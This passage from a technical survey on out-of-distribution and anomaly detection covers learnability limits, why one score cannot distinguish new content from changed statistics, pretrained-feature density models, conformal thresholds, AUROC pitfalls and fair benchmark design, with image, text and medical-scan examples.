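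A detector that trains only on normal data has to detect whatever anomalies arrive. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends their 2022 study of when this is possible. They call a problem learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its class of rules allows. The algorithm must do this at a guaranteed rate for every pair of normal and out-of-distribution sources under consideration.

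It can be proved that no algorithm succeeds for every possible pair of normal and OOD sources, except in trivial cases where the rules offer no real choice. For example, suppose the two sources are identical. If 10 percent of incoming inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything, and if 90 percent are, the best rule flags everything. The training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to tell which rule is best.

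AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for it. In the Gaussian example, the difficulty is that ranking by x is best for anomalies around 2 and ranking by −x is best for anomalies around −2, and normal data alone are not enough to determine which to use.

Detection can be hard to learn even when the sources do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that fully connected neural networks can learn to detect all OOD sources that do not overlap with the normal one only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the guarantee has little practical value.

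*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability. Uniform learning requires a single sample size, fixed in advance for a given accuracy, that works for every pair of sources. Non-uniform learning lets the algorithm draw as many samples as it needs, so harder sources can take longer.

Even non-uniform learning can fail when the sources do not overlap. After any finite number of training inputs, infinitely many pairs of sources are still consistent with the data, and an unseen input might be normal under one pair and an anomaly under another. To avoid missing anomalies, a detector has to flag nearly every unseen input, including most new normal ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a fraction α of incoming inputs are anomalies, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping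 pairs. With 10 percent anomalies, this limit is 9 percent, only one percentage point below the error from accepting everything.

The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that learning is possible whenever a sufficiently simple class of rules contains a perfect rule. In the counterexample, each rule accepts all but one of the numbers from 0 to 1.

Further assumptions make learning possible again. The table lists those that Garov and Chaudhuri studied, each in addition to sources that do not overlap.

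| Added assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not in general | Not in general |
| A known minimum gap between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the normal support has a known maximum width |
| A known limit on how sharply the density of either source changes | Yes | Yes, if the normal support has a known maximum width |
| A convex normal support, in two or more dimensions | Not in general | Not in general |
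| A convex normal support and a normal source with a density | Yes | Not in general, even with a known maximum width |

If the gap between normal data and anomalies is known, the detector can accept every input that lies within that distance of a training input. It never accepts an anomaly, and it accepts more of the normal data as the training set grows. But it can still need an enormous number of training inputs. Covering a square ten gaps wide takes a few dozen circles of radius one gap, while covering a cube of the same width in 3,072 dimensions takes more than 10^3,072 balls of that radius.

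If the normal density cannot change sharply, it must be low near any anomaly, because it is zero at the anomaly. The detector can then estimate the density and accept only regions where it is high enough. This is close to Bishop's method, and here it has a guarantee. If the support is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, the detector can accept everything enclosed by the training inputs. This fails if most normal inputs lie on the edge of a disc, because straight lines between them miss nearly all of that edge. Requiring the normal source to have a density rules this case out.

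In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) conclude from both sets of theorems that learning requires either a restricted set of rules or some structure that relates normal data to anomalies. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. But the size of a gap, the sharpness of a density and the convexity of a support all change with the coordinates, so an analyst who relies on one of these guarantees must justify its assumption in the detector's coordinates.

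## Why one number cannot separate new content from changed statistics

A radiologist who receives a flagged scan needs to know whether it shows a lesion or came from a noisier scanner. Both can raise the anomaly score by the same amount, even when the model is perfect and the analyst has chosen suitable coordinates.

### One content coordinate and 99 style coordinates

Suppose each input consists of 100 numbers. One describes its content, and the other 99 describe its style, such as noise, contrast and texture. In the normal data, all 100 are independent standard Gaussians, and the model matches their distribution exactly.

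One incoming source leaves the content alone but raises the variance of every style coordinate from 1 to 1.4. Its divergence from the model is

99 × ½ × (1.4 − 1 − ln 1.4) = 3.14 nats

Another source leaves the style alone but moves the mean of the content coordinate by 2.5 standard deviations. Its divergence is

½ × 2.5² = 3.13 nats

The two divergences are nearly equal, although only one source has new content. Each style coordinate contributes only 0.03 nats, but there are 99 of them. With 9,999 style coordinates, raising their variance by less than 4 percent would produce the same divergence.

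The style change raises the average negative log-likelihood by 19.8 nats and the content change raises it by 3.1, so likelihood detects the style change more easily. The standard deviation among normal inputs is 7.1 nats. The table gives approximate AUROCs for single inputs. The content score is the distance of the content coordinate from zero, and the style score is the length of the vector of 99 style coordinates.

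| Change | Divergence (nats) | Likelihood | Content score | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content mean moves by 2.5 | 3.13 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Style variance rises to 1.4 | 3.14 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

An analyst could detect both changes and tell them apart by keeping the content and style scores separate. The likelihood depends only on the sum of the squared scores, which is the squared distance from the centre, so an analyst cannot tell from the likelihood alone which score changed.

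Jaziri and colleagues prove that any single-number score has this weakness if different inputs can have the same score. They construct two sources that differ from the normal one and from each other by changing which inputs produce each score, but not how often each score occurs. In the example above, one source could produce only normal inputs with a positive content coordinate and the other only those with a negative one. All three sources would have the same distribution of likelihoods.

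The same construction also works against a list of scores if different inputs can produce the same list. Adding scores therefore helps only if the new scores change with the kinds of changes that occur in the data.

### Splitting the divergence by label

If every input x has a label y, the chain rule splits the divergence into two terms:

KL(Q(x,y)||P(x,y)) = KL(Q(x)||P(x)) + average over Q(x) of KL(Q(y|x)||P(y|x))

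The first term measures the change in the inputs, and the second measures the change in the labels that go with a given input, but they do not separate style from content. Suppose half of the normal photographs show cats and half show dogs, half of each were taken indoors, and every photograph clearly shows which animal it contains and whether it was taken indoors. If 90 percent of incoming photographs were taken indoors and nothing else changes, the input term is 0.368 nats and the label term is zero. If 90 percent show cats instead, both terms have the same values as before. The label term is still zero because a picture of a cat still has the label "cat".

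A new class changes the label term, but a detector cannot use that change. The normal source gives the label "horse" probability zero, so the term is infinite when a horse arrives. The analyst could reserve some probability for unknown classes, but the result would depend on the amount reserved. When the label is certain to be "horse", reserving 1 percent gives −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats, and reserving 0.01 percent gives 9.2. Computing either figure also requires the incoming label, so someone must already have recognised that the animal is new.

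Training a classifier with an extra class for "anything else" is one way to fill the gap. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The classifier could then reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines and keyboards. (They measured the similarity between the names of the classes, so "mouse" may have been close to "keyboard" for the wrong reason.)

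### How little of an image's likelihood depends on content

A label for one of ten equally common classes contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Knowing the class therefore cannot shorten the best possible code for the images by more than 3.3 bits per image on average. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh list a flow-based compressor that needs 3.34 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, or about 10,260 bits per image, so 3.3 bits is only about 0.03 percent of the code length.

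This limit applies only to the label, and the divergence of a new class can be much larger. The shapes and layouts by which people recognise objects also carry more than 3.3 bits, but they make up a small part of the likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues proposed that low-level features common to all images dominate the likelihood, and Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh tested the idea by building a model that can use only those features.

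Their local PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the 24 earlier pixels within three rows and columns of it, whereas a full PixelCNN can use all the earlier pixels. The local model's samples have plausible textures but no recognisable objects. The table gives bits per dimension, where lower figures mean higher likelihood. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Training data | Test data | Full model | Local model |
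|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the full model needs 0.13 fewer bits per dimension than the model limited to the local neighbourhood, or about 400 fewer bits per image. On SVHN, it needs no fewer. The local model also gives SVHN's house numbers a much higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's photographs, so the reversal does not require a model that can represent objects. This is consistent with earlier experiments, in which changing only the contrast of house numbers moved their likelihood to that of photographs, and SPEM still worked when the flow received noise instead of the image.

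Widening the neighbourhood from two pixels to five improved the local model on clothing, from 2.93 to 2.88 bits per dimension, but made it slightly worse on digits, from 1.48 to 1.51. Long-range structure is more specific to a dataset than local texture.

This suggests using the local model as the reference in a likelihood ratio. Subtracting the local model's log-likelihood from the full model's removes most of what the datasets share. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.969 on SVHN and from 0.602 to 0.949 on CelebA. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it rose from 0.074 to 1.000 on MNIST. Schirrmeister and colleagues had earlier used a reference model trained on a larger and more general collection of images, which gave an AUROC of 0.939 on SVHN with Glow.

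These pairs differ in both content and texture, so they do not show that the ratio detects content alone. A better test would use similar photographs of new classes, such as those in CIFAR-100. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh left that dataset out because they thought it shared classes with CIFAR-10, although the two lists of classes do not overlap.

### How detectors respond to each kind of change

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports results for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The model's likelihood detected random noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but reached only 0.520 on the new classes of CIFAR-100. Noise has completely different statistics from photographs, while CIFAR-100 has different objects from CIFAR-10 but similar statistics.

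A comparison on text supports the same conclusion, with one exception. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, converted sentences into vectors with a pretrained language model and fitted a single Gaussian to the vectors of normal sentences. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in each direction. Ranking vectors from smallest to largest distance gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest density under the Gaussian.

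One test used requests to a digital assistant as normal data and requests with an unfamiliar purpose as anomalies. Another used film reviews as normal data and texts from other collections as anomalies. With BERT, an older language model, the AUROC was 0.791 for unfamiliar purposes and 0.965 for other collections. With the newer Qwen3-4B, it was 0.903 and 0.951. A second score, based on a diffusion model of the same BERT vectors, did about equally well on both tests, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.802. Texts from other collections also differ in topic, so neither test isolates style.

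Image classifiers can instead score new content as more unusual than changed statistics. Jaziri and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that butterflies, a new class, generally scored as more unusual than mirrored photographs or ones with small adversarial changes, but the scores overlapped heavily. The best single score detected anomalies with an AUROC of 0.84, but it identified which of the five kinds of anomaly was present only 53 percent of the time. With ImageNet as the normal data, the single classifier scores identified the kind at most 23 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among five equally common kinds.

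Training a classifier to detect new content can also make it less accurate on images with changed statistics. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a separate set of images. It improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The classifier had learned to lower its confidence when an image looked unfamiliar, even if it could have identified the object.

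### A small anomaly in a whole scan

In a medical scan, the change that matters may occupy a small area. Suppose the score is the sum of contributions from 1,000 independent blocks, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the total is then √1,000, or about 32. A lesion that adds 10 to one block's contribution shifts that block by ten standard deviations, but it shifts the total by only about a third of a standard deviation.

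Kheirandish and colleagues encountered this problem with KLIP, their score for the divergence from posterior to prior. They reconstruct a CT scan from X-ray projections at 24 angles, using a diffusion model of healthy scans as the prior. At each step from noise to image, the method adds a correction that pulls the image towards the measurements. The estimated divergence is half the sum of the squared corrections, weighted by noise level and averaged over five reconstructions. The corrections are small if the measurements agree with what the prior would produce without them.

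The sum runs over every part of the image and every step, so KLIP can split it into image blocks and keep only the steps within a chosen time window. It flags a scan if any block's sum exceeds the threshold. The researchers tested it on 100 healthy scans and on copies with either an artificial star or a realistic synthetic liver tumour added. For all but the last row, they chose the block size and time window to work well on the stars.

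| Score | AUROC, stars | AUROC, tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Whole-image divergence | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Blocks only | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Time window only | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Blocks and time window | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Blocks and time window, chosen on tumours | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Nearly all of the improvement on stars comes from the blocks, while on tumours it comes from the time window. The 0.86 for stars is optimistic because the settings were chosen using the same stars. The 0.78 for tumours is a fairer estimate of performance on an anomaly not used for tuning. Choosing the settings on tumours instead raises the tumour figure to 0.87 but lowers the star figure to 0.68.

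This sensitivity may arise because diffusion models form the broad outlines of an image in the early, noisy steps and the fine details later, so the best window depends on the size of the anomaly. In a similar test on blurred photographs of faces, a scar stood out in later steps than a large prosthetic nose did. Kheirandish and colleagues describe KLIP as free of calibration because it needs no real anomalies, but choosing a window still means assuming something about what the anomalies look like.

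Stars are a poor substitute for tumours in testing a detector. CutPaste and SimpleNet, two detectors designed for industrial inspection, work on the finished images instead of the projections, which makes their task easier. They detected stars almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.993, but scored 0.505 and 0.504 on tumours. A star has sharp edges unlike anything in a healthy scan, while a tumour can resemble normal tissue in everything except its position and shape.

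The tests may also overstate how well KLIP would work in a hospital. Kheirandish and colleagues simulated the projections with the same physical model they used for reconstruction, but a real scanner never matches its model exactly.

### Keeping several statistics

Splitting a score by position and time step is one way to keep more information. Another is to compute several different statistics for each input. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes such a method, DoSE:

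1. Train a generative model on normal data.
2. Compute several statistics for each training input. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood, the log density of the latent vector under the prior, and the volume term from the change-of-variables formula.
3. Estimate how often each value of each statistic occurs in the training data, using a smoothed histogram.
4. For a new input, add the log densities of its statistics, and flag the input if the total is low.

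A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the latent term and the volume term, so opposite changes in the two can cancel. Suppose normal images have a latent term near −4,000 and a volume term near 10,000, while another dataset has terms near −5,000 and 11,000. The log-likelihood is about 6,000 for both, but either term alone would separate them. Something close to this happened with a Glow model trained on CelebA, whose likelihoods for faces and CIFAR-10 photographs overlap.

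The fourth step treats the statistics as independent. A variant of DoSE replaces steps 3 and 4 with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal combinations of values. The table gives AUROCs for Glow models.

| Normal data | Incoming data | Likelihood | Typicality test | DoSE | DoSE with joint boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
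| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mirrored CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.502 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CelebA | Mirrored CelebA | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.945 | 0.985 |

DoSE corrects the reversal on SVHN but hardly improves on likelihood for CIFAR-100. If none of the statistics changes when the objects are new, combining them does not help. In the last row, DoSE flagged mirrored faces even more reliably than photographs of animals and vehicles, although mirroring a face does not change its content. Its output is also a single number, the sum of the log densities, which does not identify the kind of change.

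The detector in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* combines likelihood with intrinsic dimension and has a similar limit. Intrinsic dimension measures complexity, so it would not distinguish a new object from a familiar one of similar complexity.

Jaziri and colleagues use many more measurements. Their method, DISC, adds noise to an image at several levels, removes it with a diffusion model trained on normal data, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions at each level. The comparisons cover pixel error, local structure, perceptual similarity, the stability of a network's internal features, and texture and frequency. For texture and frequency, DISC computes the KL divergence between histograms of the two versions, which is far easier to estimate than a divergence between distributions of whole images.

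They evaluated the resulting list in three ways. First, they fitted a detector only to normal images and measured how well it separated normal data from anomalies. Second, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the anomalies into five groups without labels. Third, they trained a small network on labelled examples to identify the five kinds. The anomalies for CIFAR-10 were adversarial images, mirrored images, images with a fifth of their pixels blacked out, butterflies and MNIST digits. The combined baseline feeds the scores of all the other detectors into the same clustering algorithm and network.

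| Normal data | Method | AUROC | Kind identified by clustering | Kind identified by trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined baseline | – | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | DISC | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | Mahalanobis distance | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet | Combined baseline | – | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | DISC | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

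On CIFAR-10, combining existing scores works as well as DISC when labelled anomalies are available, so most of the gain comes from keeping several numbers instead of one. On ImageNet, the diffusion statistics improve detection a great deal. They also take more computation, because each image needs denoising at several noise levels.

The trained network can identify only the kinds of anomaly in its training set, so it has to assign a new kind to one of them. The task in the experiment, identifying which dataset or alteration an image came from, is also easier than determining whether the image's content is new. A network could recognise MNIST by its black background without learning anything about digits.

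### Density on pretrained features

Another option is to fit the density model to features of the images instead of their pixels. An encoder, a network already trained on a large collection of images, turns each image into a vector of features. If the features describe objects and ignore most pixel detail, the density model should respond mainly to content. In the example with 100 coordinates, this means dropping the 99 style coordinates before computing the score.

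In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on the features of normal images and computed log densities with the probability flow ODE. They compared this with a simpler score, the distance to a nearby normal feature vector. With ImageNet as normal data, they averaged the AUROC over four out-of-distribution datasets. They also used microscope slides of tissue, treating those without tumours as normal and those with tumours as anomalies.

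| Normal data | Encoder | Diffusion density | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MAE, trained without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| ImageNet | DINO, trained without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ImageNet | DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet | ViT, trained with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| Tissue slides | DINO, trained on photographs | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| Tissue slides | Pathology-SSL, trained on tissue | 0.815 | 0.853 |
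| Tissue slides | Uni, trained on tissue | 0.894 | 0.884 |

The choice of encoder matters much more than the choice of score. MAE is trained to fill in hidden patches of an image, which encourages it to capture pixel detail. Because DINO is trained to give similar features to different views of the same image, it tends to capture what those views share. This difference in training may explain the gap between them, although Ding and colleagues did not test it.

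Barkley and colleagues found that encoders have improved enough for a single Gaussian to work well. They used three sizes of DINOv3, a more recent encoder, without further training or labels. The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and SSB-hard and NINCO contain similar photographs of other classes.

| Normal data | Incoming data | Small | Medium | Large |
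|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

The 0.970 for CIFAR-100 is far above the 0.571 that DoSE reached with pixel statistics. Larger encoders detected new classes in similar photographs better, but house numbers slightly worse. With the large encoder, the more elaborate diffusion-based score averaged 0.882 on the two ImageNet-200 tests, almost the same as the Gaussian's 0.887.

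These encoders bring in a great deal of outside knowledge. DINOv2, for example, was trained on 142 million images, which probably include most of the objects that count as new in these tests because the density model's training data lacks them. The pathology encoders had a similar advantage, since one of their training collections, The Cancer Genome Atlas, consists largely of tumour tissue.

A good density model is still necessary. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained diffusion models on the features of ResNet-18 classifiers. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the log density had an AUROC of 0.873 at detecting images from similar datasets and 0.917 for less similar ones. With ImageNet-200, it scored only 0.522 and 0.638. The features don't explain these low scores, because neighbour distance scored 0.816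 and 0.932 on the same vectors, and even a simple Gaussian scored 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes.

They also extend Bishop's argument for a density threshold by proving that ranking inputs by low density gives the highest possible AUROC if anomalies are spread uniformly over the space. Choosing an encoder therefore means making an assumption about where anomalies will fall.

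Studies disagree about whether models that fit the features better also detect anomalies better. Ding and colleagues found that they did when they varied the depth, learning rate and training time of models of DINOv2 features. Li and colleagues found the opposite with Gaussian mixtures. Both results can be right, because moving the covariance towards the identity matrix worsens the fit but may also give more weight to directions that are useful for detection.

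### What the features leave out

An encoder can also discard the difference needed to detect an anomaly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Nothing in its training required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. No density model on these features can fix this, because a dog and a cat with the same features get the same density.

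To estimate how much information is missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and anomalies. A real detector can't train on the anomalies, so they treat this classifier's errors as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a dataset designed to separate new classes from other changes, the error was still above 5 percent with features from the largest version of DINOv2. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so this is an estimate rather than a strict limit.

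Features can also include information that makes anomalies harder to detect. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated ImageNet from a given set of anomalies, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plant and animal photographs. The discarded directions were noise for detecting ImageNet-OOD but useful for detecting these other images, much as the style coordinates in the example are noise for one task and evidence for another.

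Encoders are especially likely to miss changed statistics, because designers want encoders to ignore them. A classifier should recognise a cat in a noisy photograph, so its features should barely change when noise is added. In the example, an encoder that outputs only the content coordinate detects the content change with an AUROC of 0.93 and the style change with an AUROC of 0.50. Jaziri and colleagues note that blacking out a few pixels can leave a network's features almost unchanged, although the damage is obvious in the image. DISC therefore pairs learned measures of similarity with fixed measures of texture and frequency.

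An analyst who wants to detect both new content and changed statistics can compute two separate scores, one from pretrained features and one from pixel statistics. A high feature score with ordinary pixel statistics suggests new content, while an ordinary feature score with unusual pixel statistics suggests a change in the camera or scanner. How well this works depends on what the encoder learned to treat as content. On the tissue slides, features learned from photographs gave an AUROC of 0.61, and features learned from pathology images gave up to 0.89. An encoder that was not trained to recognise tumours may represent one as only a slight change of texture, even though a pathologist would call it new content.

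## Setting a threshold and judging a detector

A hospital that scores its scans for anomalies needs a cutoff to decide which ones a radiologist should see. The G-test has a formula for its cutoff, but most anomaly scores don't, and errors in the fitted model affect any cutoff computed from it. The cutoff can instead be set using held-out normal data, which show what scores normal inputs actually get.

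### Ranking a new score among normal ones

The analyst sets aside n normal inputs that the model has not trained on and scores them. For a new input, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define the p-value as

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 held-out scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none are, p is 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 scores. A detector that flags inputs with p at or below 0.05 flags a new input when at most 49 of the held-out scores are at least as high as its score.

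If the new input is normal, it is one of 1,000 normal inputs, and its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It has a 5 percent chance of landing in the top 50, so the false alarm rate is 5 percent, and ties can only lower that rate.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out inputs and a new normal input is equally probable. The model does not have to be accurate, so even the Gaussian fitted to Laplace data would give the right false alarm rate, but a poor score makes the detector miss more anomalies.

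Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that time series and spatial data often break the assumption, because the order or position of the observations carries information. A change of source also breaks it. In the liver benchmark, for example, held-out slices from the training collection would not give the false alarm rate for healthy slices from the second collection. Training inputs should not be used in place of held-out ones, because an overfitted model gives its training inputs unusually high likelihoods, which makes new normal inputs look anomalous by comparison.

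A false-alarm rate that is correct overall can also be too high for one group. Suppose a detector flags the top 5 percent of a hospital's normal scans, and all of these come from a noisy scanner that produces a tenth of the normal scans. The detector then flags half of that scanner's normal scans and none from the others. Ranking each scan only against held-out scans from the same scanner fixes this. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) similarly ranks each particle shower against photons in the same energy range. Its detector searches many regions of a shower and keeps the highest score, so it ranks this maximum against the maxima of held-out showers. If a medical scan is scored by its worst block, that score also needs to be ranked against the worst-block scores of held-out scans.

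The 5 percent false alarm rate is an average over possible held-out sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that an analyst has only one such set and may be unlucky. With 999 independent held-out scores, the actual false alarm rate at the 0.05 threshold usually lies between 3.7 and 6.4 percent. The 0.001 threshold depends on the single highest held-out score, and about one analyst in seven would get more than twice the intended rate. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values valid for a chosen share of analysts, such as 90 percent. One version raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.005, which makes rare anomalies harder to detect.

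### One-sided and two-sided thresholds

A one-sided threshold is right when anomalies can move the score in only one direction. The KLODS divergence nearly meets this condition, since a low value means a close match to the prior. Likelihood needs a two-sided threshold when anomalies may be simpler than the normal data, for example when the anomalies are house numbers and the normal data are photographs.

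At the same false-alarm rate, a two-sided test catches fewer high-scoring anomalies than a one-sided test with an upper threshold, but it also catches low-scoring ones. Suppose normal scores follow N(0, 1), anomalies follow N(2, 1), and the analyst accepts 5 percent false alarms. A one-sided threshold at 1.64 catches 64 percent of the anomalies, while two-sided thresholds at ±1.96 catch 52 percent. If the anomalies follow N(−2, 1) instead, the two-sided test still catches 52 percent, but the one-sided test catches only about one in 7,500.

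For a two-sided p-value, the analyst computes a p-value from each end of the ranked scores and doubles the smaller one. If nine of 999 held-out scores are less than or equal to the new score, the p-value from the low end is 0.01 and the two-sided p-value is 0.02.

This differs from the typicality test, which places its thresholds at equal distances from the average. If normal scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a typicality test with 5 percent false alarms flags scores above 3 or below −1. These scores can't be negative, so the lower threshold never flags anything. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) reports strongly skewed log-likelihoods for ImageNet models, and sets its thresholds so that each tail contains an equal share of the training scores. Using equal tails made little difference to detection.

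Some anomalies lie in neither tail. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) pairs the typicality test with a statistic based on the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. For a Gaussian model in many dimensions, inputs built from truncated Gaussians can pass the typicality test and fail the gradient test. An input exactly at the centre passes the gradient test because its gradient is zero, but fails the typicality test because its likelihood is far too high.

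### What AUROC hides

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and a detector catches 95 percent of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Out of 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are anomalies, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are normal, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9 percent) are real. Yet if the scores of normal inputs and anomalies follow Gaussians with equal spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99. Lowering its false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would cut the false alarms to about 100, but the detector would then catch only 58 of the 100 anomalies.

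AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, and it averages over all false alarm rates, including ones that nobody would accept. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, simulate two scores that both have an AUROC of 0.9. The formulas behind them give these detection rates:

| False alarm rate | Anomalies detected, first score | Anomalies detected, second score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 46% |
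| 1% | 8.6% | 60% |
| 10% | 61% | 77% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 93% |

The first score is better only at false alarm rates too high to be useful. A test should therefore measure the detection rate at the false alarm rate the user can tolerate.

An analyst who wants to limit wasted investigations can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α. With 1,000 inputs, 5 percent of them anomalous, and α = 0.1, Hennhöfer and Preisach found that the procedure detected 0.02 percent of the anomalies with the first score and 49.5 percent with the second.

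The p-values all share one held-out set, so they are not independent. If the held-out scores happen to be low, the p-values of all new inputs shrink together (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee still holds, but that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one test of a whole batch, no longer keeps false alarms at the intended rate. When there are three new inputs for every held-out one, and large numbers of both, a Fisher test designed for 5 percent false alarms rejects 20.5 percent of normal batches.

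Having too few held-out scores can also prevent a detector from finding most anomalies. With 1,000 held-out scores, 1,000 new inputs and α = 0.1, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure must flag at least ten inputs or none. A perfect score finds every anomaly if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1 percent of them on average if it contains five. Anomalies can be flagged without false alarms making up the minimum only if 1/(n + 1) is no larger than α times the share of anomalies, where n is the number of held-out scores. With one anomaly in 1,000 inputs, that requires at least 9,999 held-out scores.

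### An AUROC far below 0.5

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, report an AUROC of 0.072 for the likelihood of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. With 10,000 images from each source, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.004. The reported value is about 100 standard deviations below that mean, so the likelihood separates the two sources well but ranks them in the wrong order.

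Reversing the sign of the score would raise 0.072 to 0.928, but knowing to reverse it requires examples of the anomalies, not just normal data. Neither sign works for every anomaly. The reversed detector would flag high likelihoods, so it would accept random noise, which a CIFAR-10 model detects perfectly with the original sign. For a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, reversing the sign would lower 0.990 to 0.010.

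Choosing the sign after the test also makes worthless scores look useful. On a test with ten normal inputs and ten anomalies, random scores have an average AUROC of 0.5. If the analyst always keeps the sign that gives the higher AUROC, the average rises to about 0.61. A legitimate remedy, such as a two-sided threshold or a likelihood ratio with a fixed reference, must be chosen before the test.

### What a fair test includes

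Each pair of datasets should appear in both directions. The table gives the AUROCs that Kim and colleagues report for Glow's likelihood.

| Pair | First set normal | Second set normal |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.072 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.085 | 0.990 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.154 | 0.985 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | 0.509 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.486 | 0.526 |

A test that used only SVHN as normal data would make likelihood look almost perfect. Corrected scores also need testing on more than one pair of datasets, since the compression and background-ratio scores each failed on some of the ten pairs that Kim and Yoon compared.

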